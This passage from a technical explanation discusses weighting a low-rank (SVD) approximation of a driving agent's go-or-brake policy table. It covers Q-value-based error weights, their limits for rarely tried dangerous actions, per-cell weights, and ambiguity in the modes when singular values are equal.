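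The Q-values may also be least reliable for the most dangerous actions, because an agent that has almost never failed to brake has little experience of what happens next. And if the reward leaves out harm to pedestrians, V(s) − Q(s, a) can be close to zero even when action a would hit one. Setting weights by hand for falls and collisions avoids this, but only for dangers someone has thought of.

A single weight per row also gives all errors in a state the same weight. Braking too hard is usually less serious than not braking at all, and accounting for this difference requires a separate weight for each cell. With separate weights, the SVD generally no longer gives the best approximation, so the analyst has to search for one numerically.

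Weighting can also make the modes harder to interpret. In the go-or-brake table, a weight of 999 makes the two singular values equal. The SVD can then return either "go" and "brake" or "go plus brake" and "go minus brake" as the two action patterns. Both pairs reproduce the policy exactly, but only the first matches the car's two actions.
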